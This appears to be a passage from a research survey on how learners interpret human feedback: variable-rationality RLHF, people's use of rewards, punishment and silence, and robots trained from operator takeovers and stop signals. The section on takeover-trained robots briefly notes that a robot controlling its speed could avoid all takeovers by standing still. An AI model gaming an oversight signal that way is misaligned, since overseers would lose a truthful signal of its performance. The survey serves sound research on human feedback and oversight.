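A fitted β treats all feedback of one kind as equally reliable, although the cake user may order sensibly at lunch and badly at night. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lets β vary from one answer to the next. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

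The researchers used questions that often lead people into known errors of judgement. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Many say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with the typical wrong one and created artificial labels that marked the wrong answer as preferred three times out of four.

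Another language model acted as a judge and estimated the probability D that a bias lay behind each preference. The learner then used

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β drops to one half, and k controls how sharply it drops. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, β is 0.98 for a preference with a 10% chance of bias and 0.02 for one with a 90% chance.

Training with this method raised the language model's accuracy from 42.4% to 67.6% on the larger of two sets of questions. Models trained on the same labels with a fixed β got about 1.7% right. A different fixed value would not have helped, because when three labels in four favour the wrong answer, the learner scores that answer higher at any positive β. If β can vary, the correct answer scores higher once its labels have more than three times the β of the labels for the wrong answer.

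The improvement depended on how well the judge could recognise each bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the varying β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one percentage point. The judge also got some biases backwards, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find out when to reverse its verdicts. The preferences alone could not have shown the learner which verdicts to reverse, just as a user's orders can't show it whether β is positive or negative.

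Horter and colleagues recognise that it may be paternalistic to let a language model decide which of a person's stated preferences to discount. They say they allow this only for errors that psychologists have documented over many years. That defence is reasonable for the question about Linda, which has a correct answer, but a textbook can't establish whether this user's cake was a mistake.

The user's own presses could replace the judge. The learner would give a very low β to each flagged order, without also counting the press as a preference for fruit. In the ten-evening record, this would leave two unflagged orders for cake and two for fruit, so the learner would remain at even odds. It would no longer treat the six flagged orders as evidence that the user wants more cake, but it would need other evidence to learn what they would rather eat. Horter and colleagues tested only language models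 as judges, so their results don't show how well a person's own flags would work.

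## Experiments on how people use feedback signals

Researchers study how people use buttons and sliders by asking them to train or judge an agent, then comparing their feedback with a learner's assumptions about it. In all the experiments in this section, people respond to an agent's behaviour rather than to their own choices. The results therefore apply more directly when an assistant orders cake unasked than when a user orders cake and regrets it.

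### What people mean by a reward or punishment

In the MIT Media Lab's video game *Sophie's Kitchen*, the player teaches a virtual agent, Sophie, to bake a cake. The player moves a slider to send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had 18 people play the game in the laboratory and told them to use the slider to give feedback on how Sophie was doing. All but one taught her the task, though how long they took depended greatly on their strategy.

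Besides giving feedback, the players used the slider to encourage things that Sophie seemed about to do. For example, a player might send a reward as Sophie turns towards the flour, hoping that Sophie will pick it up. A learner that credits each reward to the last action would learn to turn instead. A separate button for encouragement can help. Thomaz and Breazeal found that people who had one used the feedback channel less for encouragement.

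*Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007) reports experiments with a robot and a computer game in which people gave negative feedback about both what the agent had done and what it should do next. In another version of the kitchen game, Sophie responded to negative feedback by undoing the action. According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012), the agent then learned faster, and players felt it was not ignoring them.

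The faster learning doesn't prove that players wanted the action undone, because undoing a mistake also gives the agent another chance to get it right. But when the user presses the button, a food assistant could easily cancel the cake and show the menu again, as well as lower its estimate of how much the user wants cake.

People may scold an agent before it has done anything wrong. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the examples of a child and a dog who draw strong disapproval just for what they appear to intend. It adapts TAMER, which learns to predict a trainer's approval, to accept feedback on intended actions as well as past ones, so that a robot can learn to avoid an accident without having one. The off-switch formula already treats a press as being about what comes next. Since people seem to give both kinds of feedback, a learner that assumes every press is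 of one kind can misinterpret some presses.

A reward can be an incentive, which makes an action worth repeating, or a message that the action was right. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which these two purposes call for different feedback. A dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and must walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner. It must stay out of a garden, which covers the four tiles at the bottom right.

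Suppose the owner praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one. The dog can walk up, up and right along the path, then down through two garden tiles, then left to the start. The first three steps and the last one, which leaves the garden, are correct, so each lap earns four praises and two scoldings. A dog that treats praise as a message will learn the way to the house, but one that wants as much praise as possible will keep walking laps, like the robot that paced in front of the door. An owner who meant the praise as an incentive would need to praise the early steps less or punish the detours more.

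In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues analysed feedback from 39 people online. Each person watched 24 dogs take one step each, which covered every possible step in the grid. They responded with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. Thirty-six of the 39 gave feedback that would reward a dog for going round in circles. The lap through the garden earned an average total of +1.20, on a scale where treats counted as 1 and a shock as −1. Thirty-five participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all, so they did not expect the scoldings to put the dog off.

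The words "good dog" might have encouraged people to use the slider to communicate. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could give only physical rewards and punishments, such as a biscuit or a tap, and half could give only words. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people rewarded a loop, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group. In later experiments, participants trained a dog that improved over time, or learning algorithms, some of which did maximise reward. Ho and colleagues report that people strongly tended to use feedback as communication throughout.

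People interpret punishments in a similar way. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one. Both sets of results are a reason to prefer learners that treat a press as evidence over learners that merely try to minimise complaints. Armstrong also warned against the second kind.

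Ho and colleagues grouped the participants by their patterns of feedback and found two large groups. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 responded to whether the dog was allowed on the tile, so they rewarded it for walking along the path even when it was going the wrong way.

A food assistant's users may differ in the same way. Suppose the assistant orders cake, which is acceptable, when fruit would have been best. A user who compares each order with the best one will flag the cake, but a user who flags only unacceptable dishes won't. The assistant therefore shouldn't conclude from the lack of a flag that cake was the best choice.

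### What people mean by silence

Some people also use silence deliberately. In user studies reported in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), people followed a variety of training strategies. A trainer may mainly reward correct actions and give no signal after wrong ones, mainly punish wrong actions and give no signal after correct ones, or both reward and punish.

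Suppose the food assistant has an approval button as well as a flag. It starts with even odds on whether tonight's dish was a good choice, and the user presses neither button. What the assistant should conclude depends on the user's habits:

| User's habit | Approves good dishes | Flags bad dishes | Chance that an unmarked dish was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly approves | 80% | 10% | 18% |
| Mainly flags | 10% | 80% | 82% |
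| Does both | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The first user is silent after 20% of good dishes and 90% of bad ones, so silence is a bad sign. For the second user these figures are reversed, and for the third, silence carries no information. For this reason, Loftin and colleagues' algorithms take the trainer's strategy into account. The researchers report that interpreting silence accurately can make learning significantly faster.

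A learner can infer a user's habit from the signals they give. Suppose half the dishes are good, and the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to be someone who mainly approves or someone who mainly flags. The first kind of user approves 40% of all dishes and the second 5%, so after a single approval, the user is eight times as likely to be the first kind as the second. If the user then gives no signal after the next dish, the chance that it was good is 25%, already close to the 18% in the table.

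As the assistant improves, it gets harder to tell a user who mainly approves from one who both approves and flags. If 95% of dishes are good, each will approve 76% of dishes and flag very few. After 15 approvals and five silences, the odds are only about two to one that the user mainly approves. But an unmarked dish has a 19% chance of being bad if the user mainly approves, and 5% if they do both.

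The cake button records only complaints, so a user who would rather give approval can't. If such a user rarely flags anything, their silence is weak evidence, like silence from someone who rarely looks at the screen.

Players of the kitchen game gave more positive than negative feedback, which suggests that people who rarely flag mistakes may be common. Ho and colleagues' participants used rewards and punishments about equally. However, they had to respond to every step, and the steps included every possible mistake. People who can choose not to respond may let more mistakes pass.

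### Feedback that changes with the agent

MacGlashan and colleagues found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people's feedback on a decision depended on both what they were trying to teach and how the learner was currently behaving. Thomaz and Breazeal's players likewise changed how they gave rewards as they came to understand Sophie better.

This is a problem for a learner that treats feedback as a fixed reward, because people may stop rewarding good behaviour once they are used to it. Suppose an assistant scores an approval as 1, a flag as −1 and silence as 0, and serves the dessert with the highest average. When it usually served stale bread, it tried cake twice and the user approved both times, so cake averages 1. It then tries fruit, which the user likes better and approves of ten evenings in a row.

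On the eleventh evening, the user has come to expect fruit and presses nothing. The average for fruit falls to 0.91, so the assistant goes back to cake. The user flags the cake, its average falls to 0.33, and the assistant returns to fruit. After 20 more silent evenings, the average for fruit has fallen to 0.32 and the assistant tries cake again. It settles on fruit only after a second flag. The user's tastes never changed, but the assistant twice mistook a contented user's silence for a loss of interest.

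MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, changes its behaviour only when a signal arrives, so it would keep ordering fruit through those silent evenings. Their finding alone doesn't establish what people compare an action with. A user might compare tonight's dessert with the assistant's average or with what they expected, and would often press at the same times either way. The presses would differ if the assistant had just announced a new menu, which could raise the user's expectations before the assistant's average had changed.

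### What people believe about the situation

People judge an action by what they think it will lead to. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether changing this belief would change people's feedback when their goal stayed the same. Their 211 participants, mostly undergraduates at Arizona State University, helped plan routes for an elf called Elfie, who had to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie.

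The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version of the game with either dry grass or ice and snow. They then told some participants that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were safe, and told the others that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edges. They then gave feedback in three games, which they played in random order:

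- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the "off" game, they placed up to five obstacles on a planned route. Elfie's plan stayed the same up to each obstacle and changed from there.

Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't discover for themselves whether the ground was slippery. The researchers scored the feedback by how closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground rather than for stable ground.

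They used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the message's effect on feedback came through people's beliefs. This multiplies the message's effect on the slip rating by the strength of the link between that rating and the feedback:

| | Grass | Ice and snow |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the message on the slip rating | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Link between slip rating and feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
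| Indirect effect, through belief | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| Direct effect, by other routes | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The minus signs mean that reassurance lowered people's slip ratings and shifted their feedback towards routes along the edges. Both indirect effects were statistically significant, with 95% intervals of −0.920 to −0.292 for grass and −0.547 to −0.149 for ice. The difference between the two settings was not significant.

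Belief, as measured by the slip rating, accounts for just over half of the message's total effect in the grass setting and a third in the ice setting. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the researchers tried to discourage this by describing the ground instead of recommending a route. A single five-point rating may also have missed part of what people believed. The researchers assigned messages at random but could not assign beliefs, so the evidence that beliefs affected feedback is weaker than the evidence that messages did.

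A person's false belief could mislead a learner. In the values the researchers used to generate their routes, each step carries a penalty of 1 and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 100. On slippery ground, a person crossing a tile beside a hole has a one-in-three chance of slipping into it, so the average penalty for crossing is about 33, the same as for 33 extra steps. Someone who believes the ground is slippery will therefore accept a long detour to avoid the tile. If the ground is stable and the learner assumes the person knows this, it will infer that the person prefers long routes or dislikes edges for their own sake.

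Shaheen and colleagues detected no difference between comparisons, corrections and "off" interventions in how strongly beliefs affected feedback. This doesn't prove that the effects are equal, but designers have little reason to expect a stop button to avoid the influence of beliefs. The "off" game is only a rough guide to real stop buttons. Participants edited a plan at their own pace and could intervene several times, whereas someone with a stop button may have only a second to react to a moving machine.

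Watching the agent act might correct a person's beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person could stop the agent before it does the thing they fear. If the user stops Elfie at the edge every time, they will never see that the edge is safe, and the learner will keep receiving consistent but mistaken stops.

### What people believe about the agent

Someone can fully understand the situation and still misjudge the agent's ability. A skilled driver may do well to take a short road along a cliff, but a poor driver should take the longer route. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that people judge an action by how well they think the agent will act afterwards. Shortfall is instead measured as if the agent will act as well as possible afterwards.

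One experiment used videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video, so the experiment does not show which video caused the difference.

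The study also discarded a lot of data. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. Dandekar and colleagues analysed 46 people per group and counted only answers given with extremely high confidence. The results may not apply to users who are unsure about a decision, who may be the most likely to fall back on their general impression of the agent.

Whether people ought to take the agent's ability into account is a separate question. Dandekar and colleagues studied it in a simulated grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent made a random move some fraction of the time, and a simulated labeller compared routes while assuming a certain level of randomness. After training, the agents earned:

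| Randomness the labeller assumed | Agent never moves at random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when the labeller's assumption about them was correct. A labeller who thought a clumsy agent was flawless taught it to walk close to the cliffs, where it often fell off. The fourth agent, which made random moves 10% of the time, did better when the labeller assumed it was flawless.

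Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of feedback. A food assistant could do something similar after an update. Otherwise, a user who remembers the old version ordering from closed shops may cancel a late order that the new version could have handled, and the learner could mistake this distrust for a dislike of the dish.

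### Training people to fit the learner's model

Designers can try to make people behave more like the learner's model of them instead of making the model more realistic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took this approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They ran five experiments in which people compared two routes in simple grid-based games, mostly the driving game that Knox and colleagues had used.

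The researchers tried to get people to judge routes by one of three measures. Two were the points earned so far and shortfall. The third, for a version of the game in which tunnels sent the car to random places, was

change in prospects = points earned + value of the final position − value of the starting position

Unlike shortfall, this measure counts luck, so a winning lottery ticket scores well on it.

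| What the researchers changed | Target measure | People (changed / control) | Did answers move towards the target? | Did the learned reward function improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the measure beside each route | Points so far | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Shortfall | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | Points so far | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| | Shortfall | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
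| Taught them, then switched to a new game | Points so far | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Shortfall | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Points so far | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Shortfall | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reworded the question in the game with tunnels | Change in prospects | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| | Shortfall | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

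The last column needs some caution because the researchers judged improvement by looking at performance curves and did not test it statistically. Most of the groups were also very small.

Displaying the measure worked well, but it requires the true reward function, which a practical system has to learn. Teaching people to calculate shortfall worked until they moved to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired people out, and this group reported more trouble concentrating than the group taught to count points. The training also had less room to improve people's judgments, because people with no special training already tended to judge by shortfall.

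Rewording the question is the easiest change to make and the closest to relabelling a button. The question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly towards counting points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in either version of the game. In the game with tunnels, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider their prospects. That question significantly shifted their answers towards shortfall instead. A designer who changes a button's label from "that was a mistake" to "bad choice" would therefore need to test what people take the new label to mean.

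These methods shape people to suit the learner, which could defeat the purpose of asking them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the methods change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. Their experiments can't confirm this, because the researchers told participants what everything in the game was worth. A user judging their own dinner isn't told what it is worth, and training might change what they think they want or teach them not to report complaints that don't fit the model.

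People's answers can be distorted even when no one tries to influence them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people often change their answers when they believe they are training a system. Sometimes they override their own judgement to teach it a norm they think it should follow. A user who flags every cake may be trying to train a health-conscious assistant, even if they enjoyed some of them.

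Coaching users is easier to defend when it clarifies what they are being asked than when it stops them from giving certain answers. If the food assistant taught its user to flag only poor decisions, the user would stop flagging stale slices from a good bakery, and the learner would get no signal about them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of judgements for different measures, since the sets together can contain more information than one alone. The food assistant could have one button for a bad choice and another for a bad result, and a user who got a stale slice from a good bakery would press only the second.

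## Robots and vehicles that learn from human interventions

A safety driver who sees a robot car drifting towards a cyclist takes the wheel. The driver would do this even if nobody planned to train the car on the event, so flagging the bad decision this way takes no extra effort. The intervention also has an exact time, and the car's sensors record what was happening at that moment. A learning agent can learn more from this record than from a rating at the end of the trip.

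Developers of self-driving machines were already counting human interventions to measure progress. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) proposed training on them as well.

### Predicting the next takeover

Kahn and colleagues sent a small wheeled robot along pavements while a person followed with a remote control. The person took over when the robot hit something, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do one of these. The person then put it back on the pavement and let it continue. The researchers recorded 1,926 takeovers over 17.4 km, about one every nine metres.

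The training data recorded, every half metre, whether the robot was driving itself. From these records, a neural network learned to predict how likely a takeover was at each coming step, given a camera image and a planned series of steering commands. The robot then searched for the series with the lowest total risk and carried out the first command in that series.

On 2.3 km of pavement that was not in the training data, the robot travelled an average of 87.5 m between takeovers. A robot trained to imitate the driving that nobody had interrupted averaged 13.4 m. An earlier reinforcement learning method, which also penalised takeovers, averaged 2.0 m, but Kahn and colleagues rebuilt it without the original code and acknowledge that their copy was not exact. On a different 1.3 km stretch, the robot's average rose from 101.2 m to 218.3 m after it trained on its own takeovers there. That gain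 may not carry over to other streets, because the robot was tested on the same stretch where it trained.

This robot learned its task by trying to avoid takeovers, without being given a description of the task. This worked because the robot chose only its heading. A robot that also chose its speed could avoid every takeover by standing still. The approach is the opposite of safe interruptibility, which keeps interruptions from affecting what an agent learns.

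### What an undisturbed stretch of driving means

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, look more closely at the driving between takeovers. They expand on a method they had presented a year earlier in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). They assume that an operator has some region of acceptable behaviour in mind, leaves the robot alone while it stays inside, and takes over as soon as it leaves. The learner gives every action in every situation a cost, and the record of each drive limits what the costs can be:

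- If the operator left the robot alone, its actions were good enough, and their cost must be below a threshold.
- The robot's last actions before a takeover were bad, and their cost must be above the threshold.
- During the takeover, the operator's action must cost less than any alternative.

An earlier method, HG-DAgger, trains the robot to copy only the operator's actions during takeovers. Spencer and colleagues show that a robot trained this way can become very good at recovering from trouble and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding it. They also prove that, in principle, a learner can do well from only a record of when someone pressed an emergency stop.

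They tested the methods on a model car, a tenth of full size, that had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. A sample is one time step of driving:

| Method | Samples driven by the operator | Total samples before it stopped colliding | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying full demonstrations | Over 1,680 | Never stopped colliding | 0.0090 |
| Copying takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
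| Spencer and colleagues' method | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Copying the takeovers stopped the collisions sooner, but the car then weaved because most of its training data came from emergency recoveries. The other learner got examples of smooth driving from the undisturbed stretches. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues' method also learned faster than the others.

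### Learning from an operator who drives badly

A driver who brakes hard just before a collision has noticed a real problem, but a car that copied the braking would learn to stop late instead of avoiding the danger. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that a mistake is often easier to detect than to correct well. Their learner gets a reward of −1 for the action just before each intervention and 0 for everything else, and uses reinforcement learning to maximise the total. It can also train on the operator's actions during a takeover, without assuming that those actions were good.

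In simulated tests, a weak controller served as the operator. It intervened with a probability of about 95% when a separate scoring function rated its action clearly better than the robot's, and about 5% otherwise. The table shows the results with the weakest operators, on a scale where 100 is the score of a strong reference controller.

| Task | Operator's own score | RLIF | RLIF, interventions at random | Copying takeovers (HG-DAgger) |
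|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Robots learned to control their walking and hopping far better than the operators who had corrected them. They did worse when the interventions came at random times, so the timing carried information. The hopping robot still averaged 75 with random interventions, though its results varied widely, so the timing can't explain all of its improvement.

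These operators were much better at judging than at acting, because Luo and colleagues gave them a good scoring function and a poor controller. When the researchers made the scoring function worse, the robots performed worse too. The researchers also tried the method with a person supervising a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth 95% of the time after seven rounds.

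### Why someone chooses to step in

All these methods need a rule for when people intervene, and the rules so far are simple ones. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, propose a more detailed one. In their example, a household robot's arm moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. Someone watching is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, and only if they expect the robot to hit it. The model is

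chance of intervening = Φ(value of what the person would do − value of what they expect the robot to do − effort of intervening)

where Φ converts a number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 50%, Φ(1) = 84% and Φ(−1) = 16%.

Suppose intervening takes an effort of 2. If the robot is heading for the jar, the person's own action would be better than the robot's by 3 if the jar is glass and by 1 if it is plastic, so they would intervene 84% of the time for glass and 16% for plastic. If the robot is going to miss the jar, the person can't improve on the robot's action and would intervene only 2% of the time.

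A learner can use these figures to interpret silence. If it starts with even odds that the robot was heading for the jar, and nobody intervenes, the probability falls to 14% for the glass jar but only to 46% for the plastic one. Under Spencer and colleagues' rule, the learner would conclude in both cases that the robot's movement was good enough.

In practice, what the person would do and what they expect of the robot are both unknown, so MILE estimates them with neural networks trained together on the record of when people intervened and what they did. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a robot arm that had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The arm had already trained on 120 demonstrations and still couldn't do it. After four rounds of three supervised attempts, it succeeded 80% of the time, while methods that copied the operator barely improved.

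MILE also did as well as or better than the other methods in four simulated tasks, but it had an advantage there because the simulated operators used its own formula to decide when to intervene. In a fairer test with ten people, the formula predicted when they would intervene better than an ordinary neural network did, and better than always predicting that they wouldn't. The participants had first watched the robot make three attempts, so they had some idea of what it could do. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model assumes people have an accurate picture of the robot, and that it doesn't account for people who wait to see whether a mistake will become serious.

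### A stop that arrives two seconds late

People also need time to react. If a delivery robot chooses one action per second and its operator takes two seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, the stop comes two actions after the mistake.

| Time | What happens | If the learner blames the last action | If the learner blames the last two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 s | The robot drives straight on | – | – |
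| 10 s | The robot turns towards the road | – | Bad |
| 11 s | The robot brakes | Bad | Bad |
| 12 s | The operator's stop arrives | – | – |

The operator is objecting to the turn, but when the stop signal arrives, the robot's last action is braking. A learner that attributes the objection only to that action will learn that the robot should not have braked.

The usual correction is to mark every action in a window before the stop as bad. The window still includes the braking, but this matters less as the learner collects more data. Suppose the robot turns towards the road 20 times over a month, and each time it brakes before someone stops it. It also brakes 180 times for pedestrians, and nobody stops it. With the window, the learner marks all 20 turns as bad, but only 10% of the braking. Without the window, it marks the same 10% of the braking as bad and none of the turns.

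Spencer and colleagues use a window of 15 steps, or about three metres of driving. They chose this length to match their car's planning horizon, which was usually much longer than the operator's reaction time. A window has to be long enough to cover the slowest reactions, but the longer it is, the more harmless actions the learner wrongly blames. A window also can't separate two actions that always occur together. If the robot braked after every bad turn and at no other time, the learner couldn't tell which of the two was at fault.

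Reinforcement learning can also assign blame to an earlier action, because it values an action partly by what follows. If a penalty shrinks by 10% for each second of delay, turning towards the road is worth −0.9 in this example, while driving straight on is worth 0. A learner like Luo and colleagues' could therefore still find out that the turn was the mistake, but it would first have to try other actions after the turn to discover that the stop comes whether or not the robot brakes.

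These corrections deal with slow reactions to one clear mistake. An operator may instead stop the robot after losing patience with several small faults, as in Baur and colleagues' model of accumulated shortfall. The robot may also get stuck, and when it has been stuck for ten seconds, there may be no particular action to blame. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robot arms during training, and they tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), people similarly took over when a robot had trouble getting into a difficult part of a task, and gave back control once it was through.

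### Showing the operator what comes next

Another way to deal with late reactions is to let people react sooner. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) adds a display to the existing MetaDrive driving simulator that shows the car's predicted path for the next second. If the path ends in a crash, the operator can take over before it happens.

When an operator takes over early, the car never reaches the dangerous spot, so the learner gets no data about it. Cai and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that the operator would have preferred the same correction for a short way along the car's predicted path. If the operator steers left to avoid a parked van, the learner records that steering left is better than the car's own choice, both at that moment and at the next few positions the car would have passed through. It trains on these comparisons and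 also learns to copy the operator's driving.

The assumption becomes less reliable further into the future, since a car that keeps steering left will eventually leave its lane. In the simulator, the method worked best when it carried the correction forward by four steps, or 0.4 seconds. With fewer steps, the learner got too little information about the dangerous positions, and with many more, too many of the comparisons were wrong.

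A real person then supervised each method for 10,000 time steps in heavy simulated traffic:

| Method | Share of the time the person was driving | Trips completed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues' method | 29% | 76% |
| PVP, which learns to avoid takeovers | 49% | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger, in which the car asks for help | 32% | 45% |
| Spencer and colleagues' method | 69% | 1% |
| Human driver | – | 95% |

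Training with the new method took 12 minutes. The 1% for Spencer and colleagues' method is surprising after its success with the model car. One likely reason is that the model car chose from 64 prepared manoeuvres using a few features its designers had picked, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, while the simulated car received 259 numbers from its sensors and had to learn which of them mattered. Sorting actions into good enough and bad may be sufficient for the model car but far too little for the simulated one.

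Cai and colleagues also tested parts of their method separately, with a trained neural network in place of the person. The full method completed 81% of trips, compared with 42% when it copied the corrections without using the comparisons and 4% when it used the comparisons alone. So this learner needed data on what the operator did during a takeover as well as on when the operator intervened.

They ran all their experiments in simulation and assumed that the operator always knows the best correction. But the operators in *Q-OIL* chose a better action than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and they took longer routes to the goal when correcting the robot than when demonstrating the task from the start. This supports Luo and colleagues' view that people are better at noticing mistakes than at fixing them, and it suggests that a learner should treat corrections as hints.

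*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes a method that trains physical mobile robots in real time from people's interventions and demonstrations. The method needs no reward function or earlier training.

### Cautious, tolerant and tired operators

Operators who react promptly may still disagree about what deserves an intervention. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the operator intervened, and the car learned best when the operator was between the two extremes. An operator who intervened at the slightest fault did most of the driving, so the car rarely got into the situations it needed to learn about, while one who almost never intervened gave it hardly any information.

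An operator's caution also affects what a robot learns. Kahn and colleagues' operator took over when a failure seemed to be approaching, but some of those failures might never have happened. The robot would still learn to avoid those situations. As in Shaheen and colleagues' game with Elfie, nobody would then discover that those situations were safe.

A tolerant operator has the opposite effect, because a robot that learns from takeovers is no longer pushed to improve once the operator leaves it alone. Spencer and colleagues told their operator to watch for collisions and jerky steering. The trained car drove smoothly, but its average distance from obstacles was 0.40 m, compared with 0.68 m for a human driver. The operator may well have preferred a wider margin, but the car could not learn this from takeovers made for other reasons.

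Fatigue can make an operator unintentionally more tolerant of faults. Kahn and colleagues call constant monitoring tedious and costly, though they did not measure how it affected their operator's judgement. This effect could be hard to notice, because a missed fault looks like good driving. Suppose a robot averages 100 m between takeovers with an operator who catches 95% of its faults. If the operator tires and catches only 70%, the average rises to 136 m, although the robot is no better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that a robot could request supervision only when it is uncertain, which would give people less to watch, but the robot wouldn't request help when it was confident and wrong.

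Differences between operators cause similar trouble. If one operator steps in whenever the robot comes within a metre of the kerb and another waits until it is 30 cm away, driving at 50 cm will be marked as bad on some days and good enough on others. Spencer and colleagues tested an inconsistent operator in a simulated racing game, using a neural network that often scored similar situations very differently. The learner improved quickly at first but then stopped, because no single set of costs could fit the operator's decisions. In their tests with the model car, they had trained the human operator to be consistent.

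### The backspace key

Some everyday actions work as flags with far fewer of these problems. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) studied typing systems for people who can't use a keyboard. The system guesses which word a person wants, for example from a webcam image of their eyes, and the person deletes the word if the guess is wrong. People have to delete wrong words anyway, so the flag takes no extra effort. The deletion normally comes right after the mistake and applies to a single choice by the machine, and the person knows exactly which word they wanted.

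X2T counts a deleted word as 0 and a kept word as 1, and learns to predict which words the user will keep. It then combines this prediction with the original system's guess:

chance of choosing a word ∝ chance that the user keeps it × chance that the original system would choose it

Suppose the original system gives "tea" a 60% chance and "sea" a 40% chance, but the user has often deleted "tea" after looking at the screen in this way. If X2T predicts a 20% chance that the user will keep "tea" and a 90% chance for "sea", multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.12 for "tea" and 0.36 for "sea", so X2T chooses "sea" 75% of the time.

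In a study where 12 people picked words from a screen by looking at them, X2T was more accurate than the original system for ten of the participants. The original system got worse during the session, possibly because people moved their heads or the light changed, while X2T kept adjusting. Participants flagged a wrong word by deleting it. Gao and colleagues had told them which words to select, so the researchers could check the flags. In 98.6% of cases, participants deleted a wrong word or kept a right one.

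The researchers also tried X2T with one person who had a brain implant. It identified the intended choice 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the original system. This comparison may overstate X2T's advantage, because they tested the original system on brain signals recorded while the person was using X2T, and they had found in the eye-tracking study that people adapt their behaviour to the system they are using.

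The participants were copying set sentences, so they had no reason to change their minds. Someone writing an email may think of a better word and delete one that the system guessed correctly, and X2T would count that deletion as a mistake.

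## "See less often" and dislike buttons in content feeds

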